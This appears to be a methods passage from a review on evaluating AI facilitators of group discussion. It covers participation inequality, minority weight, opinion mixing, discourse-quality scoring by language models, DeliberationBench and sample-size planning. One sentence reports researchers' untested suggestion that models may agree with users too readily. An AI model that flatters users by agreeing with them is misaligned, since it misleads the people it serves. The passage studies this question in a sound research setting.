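Parisi and colleagues measured participation equality by the variance in the number of turns each member took. This variance depends on how much the group talks as well as how equally. If every member spoke twice as often, the variance would quadruple, although each member's share of the turns would stay the same. This matters because people tend to say less when an AI is also talking, which can lower the variance even if their shares don't change. In the charity experiment, groups of three took an average of 15 turns in total without a facilitator and 14 with the principles-based one. If every member had cut back in proportion, the variance would have fallen from 2.22 to 1.93. It fell only to 2.14, so turns were, if anything, slightly less equal relative to the total, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

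The Gini coefficient avoids this problem. It is the sum of the differences in turns between each pair of members, divided by the number of members times the total number of turns. If three members take 8, 5 and 2 turns, the differences are 3, 3 and 6, so the coefficient is 12 ÷ (3 × 15), or 0.27. A value of 0 means everyone spoke equally often. If one person does all the talking, the value is close to 1 in a large group but only 0.67 in a group of three, so evaluators should compare groups of the same size.

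Measures of how equally people participate also have to include those who said nothing. In *From DQI to C-DQI*, Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) calculated the Gini coefficient for words spoken in 100 committee meetings of the Israeli parliament. The most equal meeting scored 0.20 among its five speakers, but it had eight participants. If the other three were silent, including them raises the coefficient to 0.50.

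Researchers can also look at the member who contributed least, which is useful for testing facilitators because their job includes drawing out quiet people. Alsobay and colleagues found that their AI facilitator's main effect was on these members, which an average over the whole group would have partly hidden.

The participation measure in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* may have been unable to detect any effect. The researchers divided each member's number of comments by their group's average. These ratios always average 1 within a group, whether one person dominates or everyone speaks equally. The reported effects of the bot, all between −0.015 and 0.002, suggest that the researchers compared average ratios between conditions. If so, the result doesn't show that the bot left participation unchanged. Comparing the spread of the ratios would test whether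 the bot changed how evenly members participated.

Speaking time still doesn't show whether anyone listened. Evaluators can measure a member's uptake as the share of their points that another person answers, builds on or includes in a proposal:

uptake = (member's points that another person took up) ÷ (points the member made)

Measures of uptake, or how often members' points get a response, should count only people's responses. Otherwise, an AI facilitator that repeats everything would give every member a perfect score. Researchers also need to compare uptake with that in unassisted groups, because members may ignore a point for good reason. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, junior members who could send messages through the AI wrote somewhat more, but most groups still chose what the senior members preferred. Measuring uptake would help show whether the seniors considered the juniors'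 arguments before rejecting them.

### How much weight the minority gets

The formula for a minority's weight, w, that Tessler and colleagues applied to the Habermas Machine's statements also works for decisions:

final = (1 − w) × majority's position + w × minority's position

For the kitchen this is 60(1 − w) + 20w, or 60 − 40w. The unassisted committee's final share of 50% gives w = 0.25, and the 60% reached with the AI gives w = 0. If all three members had equal weight, Iris's would be one third and the kitchen would get 46.7%, so the unassisted committee already gave the majority slightly more than two thirds of the weight. Someone who tested only the committee with the AI would attribute Iris's whole loss of 0.33 to the AI, when 0.08 of it would have happened anyway.

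The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minorities more weight than their share of the group, but members' own opinions moved more often towards the majority. Evaluators should therefore calculate w for private final opinions as well as for any joint text. A secret ballot after the discussion would show whether Iris now wants to give the kitchen 60% or has only stopped arguing.

An equal share isn't always the right standard. If Iris had misread the price of the garden and the others pointed this out, a weight of zero could be reasonable. The formula also works badly when the two sides start close together. If the majority wants 60%, the minority wants 58% and everyone settles on 57%, w is 1.5, which is a poor measure of the minority's influence. A weight below zero means the group moved away from the minority, as in group polarisation. For these reasons, evaluators should use groups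 with a clear initial split and report how w varies as well as its average.

Minority weight also differs from the conformity rate, which measures how often a model gives in to a scripted majority. A model could resist every majority itself and still help a human majority get its way.

### Who changed places

Two discussions can produce the same overall distribution of opinions even though individuals changed their minds in different ways. Suppose four people rate a plan at 20, 40, 60 and 80. In one discussion, each moves halfway to the average, and they end at 35, 45, 55 and 65. In another, the same four people, in the same order, end at 55, 35, 65 and 45. The average and the spread are identical, but in the second case the person who first rated the plan lowest now rates it higher than the person who first rated it highest.

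Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, call this reshuffling opinion mixing. They measure it with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of people before and after the discussion:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs that swapped order) ÷ (all pairs)

In the first discussion, all six pairs keep their order, so τ is 1. In the second, three pairs keep their order and three swap, so τ is 0. Lower values mean more mixing. The measure isn't useful for the committee's final allocations, because everyone ends at the same figure and there is no order to compare. It suits larger groups whose members rate several proposals privately.

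Goyal and colleagues applied it to two large online forums about technology, held in collaboration with Meta. Participants read balanced briefings, talked in small groups on Stanford's automated platform and heard from experts. A randomly assigned control group only answered the two surveys. In the 2022 forum, the median τ across 71 questions was 0.248 for the 6,342 participants and 0.296 for the control group. In the 2023 forum, the medians across 44 questions were 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group. Mixing was greater among participants on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of 44 in 2023.

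The difference is consistent but small. A τ of 0.248 means that about 38% of pairs swapped order, compared with 35% in the control group, which didn't deliberate. The control group's pairs probably swapped because people don't answer a survey the same way twice. Without a control group, evaluators could mistake this noise for the effect of deliberation.

Goyal and colleagues also measured how much disagreement changed. In the control group, the variance of opinions fell slightly on almost every question. Among the 2022 participants, it fell on 43 questions and rose on 28. A third measure, stance softening, is whether people with extreme views moved towards the average. It was only slightly higher among participants than in the control group (medians of 0.591 and 0.582 in 2022). Random answers would score about 0.71, which is another reason to have a control group.

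Goyal and colleagues interpret mixing as a sign that people reconsidered their views rather than just drifting together. This is plausible, but confused or careless answers also produce mixing. The briefings and experts may also have caused some of it. Since the experiments didn't compare the automated platform with human moderators or with no moderator, they don't show whether automation increased or reduced mixing.

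### The quality of the discussion

The Discourse Quality Index (DQI) scores how people argue, using seven categories. Marco Steenbergen and colleagues introduced it in 2003 for parliamentary debates, based on Habermas's ideas about how people should reason together. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* adapted it to group chats by replacing its participation category with one for engagement. A language model, Gemma 4, then scored every message about the policy. The table shows the points available in each category and how closely Gemma's scores correlated with those of people and of a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

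| Category | What earns a high score | Points | Correlation with people | Correlation with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Responding to what others said | 0–1 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Level of justification | Explaining how reasons support a position | 0–3 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Content of justification | Appealing to the common good | 0–2 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Respect for groups | Speaking well of people the policy affects | 0–2 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
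| Respect for demands | Speaking well of others' proposals | 0–2 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Respect for counterarguments | Acknowledging and valuing opposing arguments | 0–3 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Constructive politics | Proposing a compromise | 0–2 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Total | | | 0.70 | 0.77 |

If Iris says only "I want more for the garden", she scores 0 for justification, counterarguments and constructive politics. She would score 2 or 3 in each category if she instead said, "Nora is right that the kitchen is unsafe. But the garden is the only place the playgroup can use, so could we fix the wiring now and buy the new oven next year?"

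The original index doesn't specify how to combine the categories. The self-reflection study added up the points, so justification could contribute three times as much as engagement. Shizgal and colleagues instead put every category on the same scale and averaged the scores. A discussion in which people respond to one another but give few reasons would do better under the second method.

The size of an effect is also easier to judge in points. Compared with watching a video, reflecting with AI raised a group's average score per message by 0.23 points, out of a maximum of about 15. That is equivalent to roughly one message in four scoring a point higher.

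A high score doesn't mean that the group made a good decision, or that anyone's argument influenced it. Shizgal and colleagues also point out that the index leaves out clarifying questions and counts interruptions only if someone complains about them. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025) lists alternatives, such as the listening quality index and the deliberative reasoning index, that focus on other aspects of deliberation.

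Goyal and colleagues looked for a link between how people argued and how opinions changed in 116 small groups of participants from US colleges and universities. They had language models score 6,232 statements. When a group's statements about a proposal were on average one point more supportive on a 0–2 scale, the group's opinion of it rose by 1.6 points more on a 0–10 scale. Among members who had said nothing about the proposal, the difference was 1.2 points. The link was stronger in groups whose statements were better justified, but not in groups that raised more new ideas.

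This suggests that counting new arguments may be a poor way to measure influence. But the study defined "justification" as giving examples or anecdotes, so the result may be more about storytelling than sound reasoning. The study was also observational, so members who were already leaning towards changing their minds may have spoken in a way that reflected this.

### How well models score discussions

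People can't easily score every message in a large experiment. In the self-reflection study, Gemma scored each of the 10,486 messages three times. Its scores were consistent, with a correlation of 0.95 between the group averages from separate runs.

Consistent scores can still be wrong. The researchers had people score 108 messages, and both the people and Gemma rated 89 of them relevant. Gemma's total was within one point of the human score on only 48% of those 89. Random errors of this size mostly cancel out over hundreds of groups, but a systematic error would remain, such as Gemma giving overly high scores to the style of argument it had encouraged during reflection. Evaluators could check for this by comparing Gemma's errors across conditions, although the study had only 36 human-scored messages per condition.

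The scores for single categories need particular caution. Gemma's scores for respect for groups barely correlated with the human ratings (0.05), partly because most messages get the same score, which leaves little variation to correlate. But the researchers name this category as one of three that drove the improvement in groups with opposing views, and the human ratings give little support for that claim.

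Shizgal and colleagues found much weaker agreement between models when they had six, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, apply the original index to the Israeli committee meetings. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.40 and was only 0.08 for level of justification. In the self-reflection study, by contrast, Gemma agreed best with both people and Gemini on justification. One likely reason for the difference is that Shizgal and colleagues' models gave a single score to each passage of up to 1,500 words. A passage could include several speakers, some of whom might give reasons while others didn't, so scoring one message at a time seems safer.

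Agreement between models rose to between 0.57 and 0.58 when a model wrote new scoring categories after reading the meeting transcripts. But some of these categories may just be easier to score. Models agreed most on "procedural decorum", at 0.83, which is a poor measure of whether people listened to one another. Models can also agree because they make the same mistakes. The new categories predicted judgments of overall quality about as well as the original index did, but another model, GPT-6 Luna, made most of those judgments. It matched people's judgments 82% of the time on a test of 50 short exchanges.

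For simpler judgments, a model can be as good as a typical human rater. Goyal and colleagues had four people decide whether each of 40 statements supported, opposed or was neutral about a proposal. All four agreed on only 15 statements. The researchers then compared GPT-4o with each person in turn to see which was closer to the average of the other three people's answers. GPT-4o was closer in 36 of the 160 comparisons, the person was closer in 10, and they tied in 114.

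Models may also help measure contributions that the DQI undervalues. Puschmann et al. (2026) report that open models can reliably detect emotion and storytelling in German comments about climate change on X. Those comments came from a public platform, so a model that scores them accurately may still need testing on small groups that have to make a decision.

People therefore still need to score a sample of the messages. The sample should include every condition, and the raters shouldn't know which condition a message came from. The scoring model should differ from the one being tested, and researchers should report how well it scored each category.

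### What members think of the process

Ratings of satisfaction, fairness or feeling heard are the easiest measures to collect, and they matter for legitimacy. But an average can hide one member's dissatisfaction. If Nora, Sam and Iris rate the discussion 5, 5 and 2, the average is 4, the same as if all three had rated it 4. Evaluators should therefore report the lowest rating in each group and the average among members whose view lost.

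Ratings are also a poor guide when nearly everyone is already happy, as in the charity experiment, because even a good facilitator can hardly raise them.

### DeliberationBench

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares an AI's influence with that of human deliberation, using deliberative polls as the standard. In such a poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. DeliberationBench is unrelated to DeliberationBank, the dataset of opinions used to test summaries.

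The benchmark contains 65 proposals from four such polls in the United States, on topics such as taxes, voting and how chatbots should behave. The researchers recruited 4,088 people and paired each with one of six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. They assigned three-quarters of the participants to discuss policy with the model and the rest to discuss travel. Policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after talking to a model with the average change in the earlier poll.

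The two tended to move in the same direction, both on US politics (p = 0.02) and on AI policy (p = 0.01). There was no such link among people who had talked about travel, so the conversation topic seems to have mattered. The six models had similar effects, even though people liked some much better than others.

The models did not reproduce every effect of deliberation. In the polls on US politics, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but it was essentially unchanged after conversations with a model. The overall spread of opinion fell in the polls but rose by about 0.1 points after the conversations, a change not significantly different from that in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may agree with users too readily, but they did not test this.

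A positive correlation between two sets of opinion shifts is fairly weak evidence that the shifts match. Suppose a poll moved support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −1 points, and a model moved it by +3, +2 and +1. The correlation is perfect, but the model raised support for every proposal, including the one that lost support after people deliberated. Evaluators should therefore also compare the size and direction of each shift.

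In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt advise against training models to score well on their benchmark. They say a correlation of zero or below should cause concern, but a perfect one isn't the goal. A model could also move people in the same direction as a poll by using faulty arguments. The researchers plan to test new models on simulated users first and run experiments with people only when the simulated results are unusual.

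DeliberationBench tests models only in one-on-one conversations. Its deliberative polls involved groups, but none of the tested models took part in them. The benchmark therefore can't measure whether a model calls on quiet members, makes a majority more confident or leaves an objection out of its recap. A model could influence individuals much as a deliberative poll does and still be a biased facilitator. Researchers could extend the benchmark by running new polls in which some of the small groups have an AI and others don't, then comparing the groups' opinions and decisions.

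### Why the group is the unit of analysis

Because DeliberationBench's participants never met, the researchers could treat each one as a separate observation. Members of a group influence one another, so their answers are partly repetitions of the same information. The design effect measures how much this reduces the useful size of a sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people in each group, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar members of the same group are. It is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all give the same answer. Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the effective sample size. The second charity study had 675 people in groups of three. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 2 and they provide as much information as about 338 independent people. If the members of each group all agree,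 ρ is 1 and the effective sample size is 225, the number of groups.

A similar problem arises when researchers count survey questions as separate observations. Goyal and colleagues did this in their significance tests with the 71 questions from the 2022 forum, although the same people answered them all. The result may therefore look more certain than it is.

Parisi and colleagues did plan their analysis of agreement around groups. Each of their groups tried every condition, so they could compare it with itself. They calculated the number of groups they needed as follows:

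groups = (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ d²

Here d is the smallest effect they wanted to detect, in standard deviations of the difference between two conditions. The value of z₁ depends on how strictly they guard against false positives, and z₂ on the chance they want of detecting a real effect. For the second study, d was 0.19, z₁ was 2.24 (for two comparisons at an overall 5% level) and z₂ was 0.84 (for an 80% chance of detection). This gives 3.08² ÷ 0.19², or 264 groups.

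The researchers recruited 796 people, enough for 265 groups, but had to exclude every group in which someone dropped out, which left 225. With 225 groups, the chance of detecting an effect of 0.19 falls from 80% to about 73%. The first study, which compared three models, needed 86 groups and ended with 68. These shortfalls are modest, but they are a reason not to treat the lack of a significant change in agreement as proof that facilitators don't affect it.

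Experiments in which each group tries only one condition usually need more groups, because researchers can't compare a group with itself. The number of groups needed per condition becomes 2(z₁ + z₂)² ÷ d², where d is now measured in standard deviations between groups. Detecting a d of 0.30 takes 175 groups per condition with a single comparison. The self-reflection study had about 130 per condition and reported a chance of more than 80% of detecting that effect. This formula gives about 68%, though the researchers also adjusted for members' backgrounds and starting opinions, which can raise the chance.

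### A minimal test

A useful test of an AI facilitator could have these steps:

1. Recruit groups of five and have members state their positions privately. Form some groups that start divided 3–2, some 4–1 and some unanimous.
2. Have every group make three similar decisions in random order, one without help, one with the AI and, if affordable, one with a trained human facilitator who has the same instructions.
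3. Record each member's private position again after the discussion, as well as the group's decision.
4. Choose at least one measure from each family in advance, and name the one that matters most.
5. Compare groups, not individuals, and have people check a sample of any scores that a model assigned.

Varying the size of the majority shows whether the AI treats a lone dissenter differently from a pair. The size also matters because AI may have little effect when everyone already agrees, as the self-reflection study found. Organisers should choose topics on which opinion is divided. In that study, 53% of the groups that discussed public broadcasting had no members on opposing sides, because too few recruits held one of the views.

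Evaluators need each member's position because the group's decision may not show how it was reached. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous, which made it hard to tell better judgment from greater agreement. If groups with the AI agree more than unassisted groups but give the minority less weight, evaluators should read the transcripts before calling the result an improvement.

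Evaluators can learn what the AI changes without a human facilitator, but they need one to tell whether a person in the same role would change it too. Having each group try all three conditions saves money, but members may carry habits from one discussion into the next. Randomizing the order of the conditions helps balance this out.

Detecting an effect as small as the one Parisi and colleagues planned for would require 264 groups to finish. If people dropped out at the same rate as in their second study, organisers would need to recruit about 350 groups of five, or 1,750 people. Paying them the same $15 an hour for a session of about 53 minutes would cost roughly $23,000, plus fees and the cost of human facilitators. GRAIL, the open-source experimental platform from Alsobay and colleagues, should save some of the work. But 264 groups are enough only to compare the three kinds of facilitation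 overall. Testing whether their effects differ between 3–2 and 4–1 groups would take considerably more groups.
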